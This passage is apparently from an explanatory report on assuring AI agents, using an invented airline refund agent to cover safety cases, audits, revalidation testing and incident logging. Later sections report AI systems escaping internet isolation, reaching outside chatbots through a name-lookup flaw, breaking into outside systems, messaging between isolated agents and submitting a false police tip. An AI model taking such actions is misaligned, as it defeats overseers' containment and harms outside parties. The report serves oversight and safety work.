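The fallback also needs enough capacity. If the invented airline switches its agent off, employees receive about 14 requests an hour. At 12 minutes each, that keeps nearly three people busy day and night. If 500 customers write within an hour after a storm, the airline would need 100 people. Without them, switching off the agent leaves customers without an answer, so managers will hesitate to do it when they most need to.

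### What limits human approval

Approval protects the airline only if the agent can't act without it. Rabanser and colleagues mention that OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, made a purchase without the user's confirmation. The payment tool should therefore require a record of approval that the agent can't create.

That record also has to identify what the person approved. FORGE's airline rules required a customer's confirmation before a change, but a "yes" from anywhere earlier in the conversation counted, even if it was about a different booking. The invented airline should tie each approval to one booking, one amount and one recipient, and let it expire if the facts change. For example, an employee's approval of a $700 refund for a cancelled flight should expire if the airline reinstates the flight.

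The volume of requests is a harder limit on human review. Suppose the agent requests 2,000 legitimate refunds and 100 unauthorised ones a month. Checking them all takes 105 hours at three minutes each. An employee who approved everything without reading it would be right 95% of the time and would rarely see a sign of a mistake. Without the rule checker, a reviewer would have to catch 99 of the 100 unauthorised requests to meet the airline's limit. If the rule checker removes most of them first, the rest are rarer and probably harder to spot.

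The airline can test its employees the same way it tests the checker, by planting requests that they should refuse. But showing that they miss at most 1% takes 299 planted requests without a miss. At ten a month, that would take two and a half years, and the result would combine the performance of several people, some of whom would have changed jobs, become tired or learned to recognise the planted requests. The airline should therefore not rely on employee approval to catch 99% of the requests that should be refused. It should reserve approval for a small number of large or unusual refunds and have the payment tool enforce the $500 limit.

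## Arguing that the system is safe enough to deploy

The invented airline now has tests of its code, scores for its model, thousands of simulated runs and a rule checker. Its managers still have to decide whether this evidence justifies letting the agent pay refunds. An assurance case puts the reasoning for such a decision in writing so that others can check it for mistakes. When the case argues that a system is safe, engineers call it a safety case. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the first safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026).

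### What an assurance case contains

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual parts of a safety case. A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system. Evidence is something readers can trust as fact, such as a test result. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

Safety cases sometimes present evidence without an argument linking it to the claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published AI safety case for doing this with the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack. An undated essay, *What Do We Actually Mean by AI Safety?*, illustrates the problem with a charity's agent that completes 10,000 tests without leaking a donor's details. The tests alone establish only that the agent passed them and that nobody saw a leak. The charity can conclude that the agent won't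 leak in use only if it also has reasons to think that the tests resemble real use and that the testers would have noticed a leak. It would need something like permissions that keep donor records out of the agent's reach to conclude that the agent can't leak them.

An assumption is a statement that the argument relies on without supporting it. A defeater is a reason why the argument may fail. Some defeaters contradict the claim, as an actual unauthorised refund would. Others cast doubt on the evidence, such as the airline's finding that its model judge passed 30% of unacceptable runs. Still others show that the claim may not follow from the test results, even if every result is correct. These are easy to miss because nothing in the test reports looks wrong.

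### The refund case in Goal Structuring Notation

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a way to draw an assurance case as a diagram. Rectangles hold claims, called goals. Parallelograms hold strategies, which explain how smaller goals together support a larger one. Circles hold evidence, and rounded boxes and ovals hold context and assumptions. Arrows run from each goal to whatever supports it. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) uses GSN for advanced AI systems.

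A compact case for the invented airline's first hazard, a refund that its rules do not allow, could look like this in plain text:

```
G1  At most 1 unauthorised refund per 10,000 requests
|   Context: the stated operating conditions; this version of the system;
|            "unauthorised" means breaking R1 or the fare rules
|
+-- Strategy: a refund goes wrong only if the agent attempts it
    and the rule checker misses it
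    |
    +-- G2  Every payment passes through the rule checker
    |       Evidence: harness tests on all three routes to payment
    |
    +-- G3  The agent attempts an unauthorised refund in at most
    |       1 in 100 requests
    |       Evidence: 299 simulated runs without an attempt;
    |                 the model reads 95% of fare rules correctly
    |
    +-- G4  The checker misses at most 1% of attempts
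    |       Evidence: 299 planted attempts, all blocked
    |       Assumption: the agent's own attempts are as easy to catch
    |
    +-- G5  The test conditions match real use
            Evidence: test mix compared with last year's requests;
                      1,500 runs with the payment reply missing;
                      a live trial of 500 requests
```

Software testing supplies the evidence for G2. The three routes are the chat, the storm program and the supervisors' screen. One of the tests fails if somebody removes the checker.

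Model validation provides only a rough cross-check on G3. The agent handles about 2,000 refunds a month. If the model misreads the rule in 5% of them, and half of those mistakes favour the customer, the agent will attempt about 50 unauthorised refunds a month, or 1 in 200 requests. That is consistent with the limit of 1 in 100. If the estimate had been 1 in 20, the airline would have had to find out why the simulated runs looked so much better.

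The limits in G3 and G4 add up to the whole tolerated rate, so the case leaves no allowance for refunds that go wrong in some other way.

### A defeater that changes the decision

Before the launch, an independent reviewer reads the assumption under G4 and asks where the checker gets its fare rules. The checker reads the same copy of the rules as the agent. The rules were complete in all 299 attempts the engineers planted, so none of those tests could show what happens when the copy is faulty.

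The reviewer remembers the fault tests in which the fare rules arrived without their last page and 14 of 50 runs were unacceptable. She has the engineers repeat the 50 runs with the checker switched on. The agent attempts an unauthorised refund in 10 of them, and the checker approves all 10. The airline's logs show that the rules load incompletely for 60 of its 10,000 monthly requests, so the expected number of unauthorised refunds from this cause is

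60 × 10/50 = 12 a month

The airline tolerates one. Yet no test result in the case was wrong. Twelve attempts a month are well below G3's limit of 100, and the checker blocked every planted attempt.

The managers had planned to let the agent refund up to $500 on its own. They now launch it for date changes only and send every refund to an employee, which takes about 100 hours a month at three minutes per refund. Meanwhile, the engineers make the harness reject incomplete fare rules and have the checker load its own copy from the source. They also plant about 600 attempts instead of 299, to show that the checker misses at most 0.5% of them. The two limits then allow half an unauthorised refund a month, which leaves the other half for causes nobody has thought of.

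### Who should do what

| Who | Work | Part of the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Build the controls, test the harness, fix faults | G2 |
| Model validators | Measure the errors of the model and the judge; check that the samples support the stated rates | G3 |
| Safety engineers | Analyse hazards, inject faults, plant attempts, write the argument | Strategy, G4 and G5 |
| Operating business | Set the operating conditions and the tolerated rate; staff the handovers; accept or refuse the remaining risk | G1 and its context |
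| Independent reviewer | Look for defeaters, repeat some of the tests, report to someone above the launch manager | All of it |

The business has to set the tolerated rate of unauthorised refunds because its money and its customers are at risk. Developers can estimate that a change will reduce them from three a month to one, but they have no special knowledge of whether one is acceptable. A small airline could give one person both engineering roles, but the reviewer must be somebody else with enough authority to delay the launch, much as banks require for effective challenge.

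Lee and colleagues propose a similar division of work between organisations. Developers would build and update the case, and a government body or accredited third party would check it. A registry would keep the approved versions so that overseers could compare systems and trace changes.

### Independent assessment in other industries and in AI

Safety-critical industries usually require reviewers to be independent, and require more independence where failures would be worse. Under IEC 61508, the standard for industrial control systems, a separate person may assess the least critical safety functions, but a separate organisation must assess the most critical ones. DO-178C, the aircraft software standard, requires someone other than the author to check certain work, and the list of these checks is longest for software whose failure could be catastrophic. Assessors in these industries can check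 a system against requirements that someone else has already written.

AI companies have recently begun to set up something similar for their most capable models. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally this documentation would be as rigorous as a safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". The company acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be difficult because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

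In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's protections for a model from training to public release. A model has to pass a safety review, which covers both the model and its safeguards, before it moves to the next stage. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), summarises the stages:

| Stage | Main protections | Evidence gathered before entry |
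|---|---|---|
| Research, in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring | Continual attacks on the isolation by teams of OpenAI's own models |
| Use by staff | Model alignment, classifiers, monitoring | Tests of alignment and of how easily the model can be monitored, including replays of old coding sessions |
| Public release | Model alignment, classifiers, later investigation | More safety tests and automated attacks; outside testing for the most capable models |

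An incident in September shows how one claim in a safety argument can fail while the others hold. According to 日本時事新聞, an OpenAI agent in training used a flaw in the network's name-lookup system to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff took about another two and a half hours to stop the work. A claim that OpenAI could contain the agent quickly would have been false, even though detection worked. OpenAI's central stop system can now end a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

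The company still makes the final decision. Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI is rewriting, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, company leaders approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions. The advisory group therefore has less power than the airline's reviewer, who can delay a launch.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would independently evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. They work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, under protocols that cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, disputes and publication. This gives assessors much more information than testing a model from outside. But the arrangement is voluntary, so it offers less protection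 than an assessment that a regulator can demand.

The US government has since set dates for six companies. On December 3, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic promised that by the end of the year each would have its own safety team and an outside auditor to check its models, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also committed to having minimum internal standards for their controls by January 31, 2027, and aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

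Published criteria are the main thing missing. The companies will write their own minimum standards, and they can hire their auditors a month before those standards are due. OpenAI's September guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations and incident investigation, but the company said the framework that would codify them was still in progress. An auditor can check whether a company followed its own procedure but, unlike an aircraft assessor, has no agreed level of acceptable risk for judging whether the system is safe enough.

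State law may help to define who counts as a qualified auditor. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) describes two California bills that had passed the legislature by September 9 and were headed to the governor. SB 813 would create a process for designating independent organisations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would set registration and independence requirements for AI auditors. Lehane is OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, and OpenAI endorsed both bills. He wants federal safety requirements to apply only to the few laboratories with the most capable models, so those requirements would not provide the invented airline with an auditor or a standard for its agent.

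### Two attempts to improve AI safety cases

Feakins and colleagues argue that people who write safety cases for frontier AI took the term from safety engineering but left out much of the method. In their view, the typical AI case begins after development, when the developer tests the finished model, finds no dangerous behaviour, and concludes that it is safe to release. Safety engineers start the case when development starts and update it until the system is retired. For example, an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its designers made throughout development, and tests such as firing birds at it are only part of the argument for its safety.

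This criticism applies to business agents too. Most of the evidence in the airline's refund case comes from tests of a finished system. The airline could also cite design decisions as evidence, such as its use of unique refund numbers. These numbers would be stronger evidence of protection against repeated payment requests than a few hundred more clean runs, because engineers can check directly that they cover every refund.

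Feakins and colleagues also work through an example, based on earlier theoretical sketches, with two dangers: a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims, and one that helps people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The example illustrates how a risk assessment can be used in a safety argument, but it doesn't test whether the method works on a real system.

Lee and colleagues provide a vocabulary and a set of templates. They sort arguments into five types and evidence into seven families, including test results, expert judgement, formal proofs and operating records. Their four larger patterns cover recurring problems in AI, such as handling updates and evaluating a system when no right answer is known.

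When there is no known right answer, developers often argue that the system is no worse than whatever it replaces. If the invented airline's employees make three unauthorised refunds per 10,000 requests and the agent makes two, the agent passes this comparison but still fails G1. Comparing the agent with employees is reasonable, but the airline has to choose its standard before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to choose one the agent meets.

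Unlike Feakins and colleagues, Lee and colleagues applied their approach to a real system, which uses AI to evaluate tenders for a government. This is evidence that people can fill in the templates for a working system. To find out whether the templates improve decisions, someone would have to give the same systems to reviewers with and without the templates and compare the faults each group found.

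### Do safety cases encourage people to deceive themselves?

Nancy Leveson, one of the developers of STPA, objected to safety cases in a 2011 paper on their use in certification. People who set out to argue that a system is safe look for evidence that it is and tend to overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't, a pattern called confirmation bias. She wanted engineers to look instead for ways the system could cause harm, as they do in hazard analysis.

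A British accident supports her concern. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 concluded that the aircraft's safety case should have identified the danger but did not. The people responsible had widely assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had been in service for some thirty years. The company acting as independent adviser also failed to scrutinise the work properly, so having an independent adviser does not guarantee that a safety case is sound.

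AI researchers have raised the same objection. The discussion *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* warns that building an argument for safety may encourage motivated reasoning. It also quotes a reply from Joshua Clymer, who expects most of the value of safety cases to come from clearer thinking. He reports that writing them made him notice that a problem can be too rare to appear in tests but still common enough to occur in use.

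Feakins and colleagues reply that a good safety case grows out of risk management, which begins by looking for hazards. They agree that a case written at the end can become "paper safety", a document that only confirms a decision already made. But they are sceptical of the remedy Clymer and colleagues suggested, which is to review the safety case alongside a separate "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues say that the risk case's inventors meant it to replace safety cases, and that authorities including Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected it.

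Leveson's objection holds when people write the argument first. The airline's original diagram was tidy and its numbers were correct, but relying on it would have led to 12 unauthorised refunds a month. The evidence against it came from fault injection, which is a search for failures. Drawing the diagram still helped, because the engineers had to write down their assumption that the agent's attempts would be as easy to catch as planted ones, so the reviewer knew where to look. The airline can reduce the bias by paying the reviewer regardless of the result, and by deciding before the tests which results would stop the launch.

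### Can anyone write such a case for a highly capable agent?

Long (2026), a doctoral student in the University of York's safety assurance community, raises a more basic objection in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*. Before engineers can argue that a system is safe, they have to define its boundary, its operating conditions and what counts as harm. Long argues that doing this for a highly capable AI system immediately raises unsolved scientific problems that researchers study in agent foundations, the basic theory of what agents are and how they behave.

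In July 2026, during an internal security evaluation, OpenAI's models got around the controls that were supposed to keep them off the internet, an incident 日本時事新聞 also describes. The models used an internal service that stores software packages to reach the internet and break into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also wrote files to the service to pass messages between agents that should have been isolated from one another. A safety argument that covered only the isolated environments would have left out the service that connected them.

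Engineers can repair a particular gap like this one. It is harder to know when the list of gaps is complete, since a more capable agent may find routes that its developers can't imagine. Operating conditions are similarly hard to list in full, because an agent that can take on almost any task may also change its surroundings as it works. Another post, *Embedded Agency as a lens on LLM systems*, expresses doubt that anyone can give strong assurances about a system not designed to be formally verifiable.

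One reply is that writing a safety case helps identify what research is missing. Pfau (2025), in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, explains that a team at the UK AI Security Institute breaks broad safety claims into smaller problems that researchers can work on in parallel. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) does this for a method that trains a model through a debate game. It rests on four claims: the model has become good at the game, being good at the game means it is mostly honest, it will not become much less honest in use, and its users can tolerate some errors. The sketch presents its argument as one that could become compelling if researchers solve the open problems it identifies.

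This reply is a good reason to write sketches, but Long's point about deployment largely stands, because a developer who can list the unsolved problems in a safety argument does not yet have an argument for releasing the model.

The airline is in a much better position:

| | Invented airline's agent | Highly capable general agent |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Three known routes to payment, one customer's booking at a time | Every system the agent can reach, perhaps by routes that nobody knows about |
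| Operating conditions | Listed users and tasks; other requests go to an employee | Almost any task, in surroundings that the agent may change |
| Harm | Mostly wrong payments and bookings, which appear in records | Open-ended, sometimes delayed or hard to recognise |
| Main support for the claim | Limits that ordinary code enforces | Isolation, monitoring, and claims about the model's honesty or aims |

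The airline's supplier may well sell it one of the world's most capable models. The refund case can still hold, because it relies on every payment passing through a checker that the agent can't influence. The model doesn't have to be honest or share the airline's aims. If the airline later gave the agent a command line and open internet access, its engineers could no longer be sure they had listed every route to a payment, and G2 would have the problem Long describes.

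## Keeping the evidence valid after changes

The refund case covers one version of the agent under stated conditions. Suppose the invented airline has repaired its rule checker and now lets the agent pay refunds of up to $500 on its own. The airline's evidence can still go out of date even if the harness stays the same, as happened between March and June in the first section. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* advises developers to record every change to a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow and to retest whatever it affects. Mirto and colleagues found little research on how to do this over a system's life.

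### What each change invalidates

A revalidation trigger is a change or observation that makes earlier evidence insufficient and calls for new tests. The airline agrees on its triggers before launch, when nobody is in a hurry to install an update:

| Trigger | Evidence that no longer holds | What the airline reruns |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier changes the model or withdraws the version in use | Fare-rule scores, success rates, responses to faults, rate of unauthorised attempts | The whole simulator suite, including fault injection and the 299 runs without an unauthorised attempt |
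| Someone edits the agent's instructions | Success rates, especially on tasks that the edit concerns | The regression suite, plus reworded requests for those tasks |
| A tool's description or interface changes | Contract tests; results that depend on how the agent uses the tool | Contract tests, scripted-model tests, simulated requests that need the tool |
| The airline issues new fare rules | Fare-rule scores; expected refunds in old tests | Corrected tests, new fare-rule questions, planted attempts that break the new rules |
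| The agent has saved 50 new notes, or any note about a fee or refund | Results from runs with older notes | 200 requests with the current notes, and again with none |
| One kind of request doubles its share of the workload | The overall failure rate, which gave each kind its old weight | The weighted calculation, with more runs of the growing kind |
| A new group of users gets access | The operating conditions and the hazard analysis | Both, followed by tests with the new users' requests |
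| The checker blocks more than 100 attempts in a month, or an unauthorised refund goes out | The claim that attempts are rare, or the main claim itself | Replays of the cases, with employees approving all refunds in the meantime |

Few changes invalidate all the evidence. The tests of the $500 limit remain valid after a change of model, because that code gives the same result whichever model requests the payment. The results of the planted attempts remain only partly valid. The checker will still block those attempts, but a new model may make mistakes that the engineers' script didn't include. Evidence for limits in ordinary code stays valid longer, which is another reason to put important limits there.

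*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a compact, frozen regression suite that covers the main workflows and past failures. It runs automatically after a change to the model, the prompt templates, the ranking of retrieved documents, or a large part of the documents themselves. The expected answers in a frozen suite still need updating when the rules behind them change. After new fare rules, for example, the expected answer in an old test may be a refund that the airline no longer owes.

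The supplier may also update the model without notice, so the airline should ask for a fixed version that changes only when the airline chooses. The airline can also run the same 50 simulated requests every night, for $25. If about 45 usually succeed and one night only 35 do, something has probably changed. A fall in the success rate from 90% to 87% would be hard to detect this way, because it means only one or two fewer successes out of 50, which is within the normal variation.

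### How many runs a comparison needs

That smaller fall would still mean 300 more badly handled requests a month. Suppose the supplier offers a new model, and the airline wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall from p₁ = 90% to p₂ = 87%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed. The number of independent runs it needs of each version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)² ≈ 7.85 × 0.2031 / 0.0009 ≈ 1,770

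The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection, called power. Testing both versions takes 3,540 runs in total and costs $1,770. Each run should use a different request, because repeating the same one adds less information. With only 300 runs of each version, the airline would have about a 21% chance of detecting the fall, so a small test that finds no significant difference is weak evidence that the update is harmless.

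A paired comparison, in which both versions attempt the same requests, can require far fewer runs. Suppose the new version fails on 5% of requests that the old one handled and succeeds on 2% that the old one failed. The success rate has again fallen by three points, but McNemar's test needs only about 610 requests, or 1,220 runs. With that many requests, the 95% interval for the change is about ±2.1 points, so if the measured change is zero, the airline can rule out a three-point fall. Pairing reduces the number of runs only when the two versions tend to succeed on the same requests, so it doesn't help if each version independently fails on a random tenth of requests.

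Sequential testing saves runs by checking the evidence after each one. Earlier, the airline raised its risk of passing a bad agent by extending a test after a failure. A sequential test avoids this because its stopping rule, fixed in advance, allows for the repeated checks. If the airline treats the old rate of 90% as known, it can add up this quantity over the new version's runs:

ln [P(result | 87%) / P(result | 90%)]

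Each success lowers the total by 0.034 and each failure raises it by 0.262. The airline accepts the new version if the total falls to −1.56 and rejects it if the total reaches +2.77. These limits give roughly a 5% risk of rejecting a version that still succeeds 90% of the time and a 20% risk of accepting one that succeeds 87% of the time. The test takes about 310 runs on average if the true success rate is 90% and 410 if it is 87%, compared with about 670 for a fixed-length test against the same known rate. A single test can take much longer than the average.

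In *AgentAssay*, Bhardwaj (2026) measured how many runs sequential testing saves on agents for online shopping, customer support and programming. Each test could end in a pass, a fail or an "inconclusive", which calls for more runs. Tests for a ten-point fall in success rate stopped after 22 runs instead of 100, a saving of 78%. However, every agent's success rate stayed at 100% throughout the experiments, so the tests stopped about as early as they could, and the experiments did not show whether they would catch a real fall. Bhardwaj also reports a saving of 100% from analysing recorded runs instead of making new ones, but recordings of an old version can't show how a new model will behave.

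### Choosing a smaller test

The airline could also run fewer requests. She and Lin (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, studied an agent that answers questions about data for tens of thousands of monthly users. Its full test has 519 questions and takes about three hours. They used 287 early runs of the test to choose smaller sets of questions, then checked on 287 later runs how closely 200 questions reproduced the full score:

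| How they chose the 200 questions | Average error |
|---|---|
| At random | 1.8 points |
| Fixed set: one question from each of 200 levels of difficulty | 1.4 points |
| Adaptive: each choice depends on the answers so far | 1.0 point |

They deployed the fixed set, although it was less accurate, because it is simpler to run. Every version also answers the same questions, so engineers can see exactly which ones a new version has started to fail. The set worked almost as well on five other families of agents. Skipping questions with stable past results and reusing their old verdicts was less accurate than running a random selection of about the same size. The average error was 1.5 points, even though 69% of the questions still ran, compared with 0.9 points for the random selection.

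She and Lin recommend rebuilding the set after significant changes to the model, prompts or tools, and running the full test periodically. They did not measure how many regressions a smaller set would miss. An average error of 1.4 points is large for an airline trying to detect a three-point fall.

Tests of coding agents allow larger savings, but with larger errors. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (Ayyad, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that groups tasks by past results and picks those on which the agent's earlier behaviour was most typical. Using 10% of the tasks cut the total token use of six runs from 3.44 billion to 345 million, and the median error stayed below 5%. That is accurate enough to catch a badly broken update during development, but not to approve a release.

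*CASPER* (2026) first runs the groups of tests whose results a given change is most likely to worsen. The airline could start with the refund tests after someone edits the refund tool's description, though *CASPER* leaves changes to tool integrations for future work. Neither approach justifies cutting the tests for serious hazards, because a new version could keep the 90% success rate while making three times as many unauthorised refunds.

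### Releasing a version in stages

A staged release limits the harm from faults that the tests missed. The airline first sends 5% of its requests, or 500 a month, to the new version. About 100 of these involve a refund, and an employee checks each of those 100, which takes five hours.

Suppose an undetected flaw makes the new version issue an unauthorised refund in 1 of every 200 requests. A full release would cause about 50 unauthorised refunds a month. A month at the 5% stage would cause 2.5 on average, with a 92% chance of at least one. If the flaw affects only 1 request in 1,000, that chance falls to 39%. A month without an unauthorised refund therefore justifies moving to 25% of requests, but not to all of them.

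The airline should assign requests to the two versions at random and run both over the same weeks. Otherwise a storm could make the new version look worse than it is. To be able to undo the change, the airline also needs to keep the old version and a copy of the agent's notes from before the change. Without that copy, the old version would resume work with notes that the new one wrote. If the supplier has withdrawn the old model, the airline's only fallback is to give the requests to employees.

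### Change control for AI medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually has to review a significant change to a medical device before the manufacturer sells the changed version. A manufacturer that retrains its AI model every few months would need a review each time. Manufacturers can avoid this with an optional predetermined change control plan, which lets the FDA authorise specific future changes along with the original device.

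FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers, explains the plan's three parts. The current version of the guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), has the same three. The last column applies them to the invented airline:

| Part | What the manufacturer specifies in advance | The airline's plan for new fare rules |
|---|---|---|
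| Description of modifications | Each planned change, and whether people or software will make it | The fare specialist replaces the rules; the tools, limits and users stay the same |
| Modification protocol | Data, retraining, performance tests with acceptance criteria, and update procedure | 200 new questions with at least 95% right; every planted attempt blocked; release to 5% of requests first |
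| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined, compared with the unmodified device | Saved notes may contradict the new rules, so the airline deletes notes about fares |

The FDA recommends that a manufacturer's plan for changes contain a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify, and a traceability table that links each change to its test methods. In one example, the plan for an imaging system that highlights possible cancers allows the manufacturer to retrain the model for speed, as long as its measured accuracy in finding real lesions and in avoiding false alarms does not fall below a set level. The retrained model is 20% faster and statistically equivalent in accuracy, so the manufacturer can record the analysis and release the model without a new submission.

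The manufacturer then wants to use the system with a different dose of its imaging drug. The plan doesn't mention this, and the change could significantly affect safety, so it needs a new submission. A change that is in the plan but fails its acceptance criteria will probably need one too, and so will most changes to the plan itself.

### When someone else makes the change

This approach transfers well to changes the airline controls, such as new fare rules or a clearer tool description. The airline has to set the acceptance criteria before anyone sees the results, which makes it harder to excuse a disappointing score. Comparing each version with the original also helps catch gradual decline. If five updates in a row each lower the success rate by one percentage point, each may look harmless compared with the version before it, but the rate will have fallen from 90% to 85%.

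The FDA's approach works poorly for a new model from the supplier. A device manufacturer can describe its training data and how it will retrain the model. The airline usually knows neither, so it can fill in only the parts of the protocol about testing and release. "The supplier will improve the model" is not a specific modification. The airline should therefore treat a new model as the FDA treats a change outside the plan, with the full set of tests and a new decision by its managers. It should do the same when it raises the agent's refund limit or adds a tool.

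Memory is closest to what the FDA calls automatic modifications, in which a device updates itself. The FDA's guidance covers such devices, and the agency suggests that manufacturers set clear boundaries on what may change. The guidance also applies to generative AI but has no specific recommendations for it.

The airline could let the agent save a customer's seat preference but never a rule about money, and it could delete every note after 30 days. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* recommends controls on where notes come from, how they expire and what happens when they conflict. The airline could then test how the remaining notes affect the agent. Suppose the agent wrongly waives a fee in 12 of 200 simulated requests with its current notes and in 1 of 200 with none. The notes are probably the cause, and engineers can remove them in groups to find out which ones. They can find the bad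 notes only if the airline has recorded when and why the agent saved each one.

### Logs that let someone reconstruct a run

When a refund goes wrong, the airline can't find out why by repeating the request, because the agent may act differently the second time. The log has to hold the original run. For the invented agent, that means:

- the versions of the model, instructions, tool descriptions and fare rules
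- the text the model received, including its notes, and everything it wrote
- each tool call with its result, and each decision by the rule checker
- approvals and handovers, with the person responsible
- payments, booking changes and later corrections

The airline should restrict access to these records, because they contain customers' private messages. It also has to count ordinary requests to calculate failure rates. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* illustrates this with 479 occasions on which test vehicles from four companies left automated mode on California roads. Ranking the companies by total gives a different order from ranking them by rate per mile. Likewise, 60 blocked refunds among 15,000 requests in a stormy month is the same rate as 40 among 10,000.

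Complete logs also let a company look for incidents it missed at the time. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search missed a group of runs with internet access, which contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million the scan flagged. It found no other incidents as severe. A reliable record of which runs had internet access would have made the first search much easier.

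### Turning near misses into tests

Engineers in many industries use a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system, or FRACAS. They report each failure, find its cause, correct it and check that the correction worked. Near misses belong in the system too, because they reveal a weakness before anyone gets hurt.

Suppose the invented airline's checker blocks a $240 refund to a customer who has already taken her flight. Engineers find in the log that the booking record still listed the flight as "open", which the agent took to mean unused. They build a simulated booking with the same status and write 20 versions of the request. They first confirm that the current agent makes the mistake, since a test it already passes would not show whether the repair worked. They then correct the status and rerun all 20 versions, including five that the person making the repair has not seen. They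 add the case to the regression suite so that it runs again when the supplier changes the model.

### A false tip to the police

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 made up and carried out example tasks on random web pages. One page described an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. The model submitted a tip about seeing someone "matching the description", although the site gave no description.

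Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the instructions barred the model from logging in, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". Nothing outside the model blocked this ordinary action.

The police learned of the tip on October 7, when Anthropic told them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). That was 81 days after Claude submitted it. The website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators, but the police still called the delay of more than two months in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". If the spam filter had let the tip through, detectives could have spent those weeks on a false lead. Anthropic planned to keep its internal evaluations off the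 live internet until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

Aviation has firmer reporting arrangements. In the United States, aircraft operators must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent investigator, of accidents and certain serious incidents. Pilots, controllers and mechanics can report lesser events confidentially to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the reports. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days.

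Anthropic investigated its own model, chose which cases to describe and withheld the names of the organisations, partly at their request. It did notify the government agencies involved, and it now publishes separate reports on its models' behaviour between the risk reports it issues every three to six months. OpenAI disclosed six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour in September, according to Fortune. These disclosures give other developers useful examples, but a company that investigates itself has reasons to play down what it finds, and readers can't easily compare incidents when each company describes them in its own way.

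AI companies have better records than most accident investigators. An aircraft's recorders capture only selected measurements and sounds, while a transcript can contain everything a model read and wrote, and engineers can replay it from any point. The invented airline can combine both approaches. It sends serious cases to its independent reviewer, informs affected customers within three days, and doesn't punish employees who report that they approved a wrong refund.
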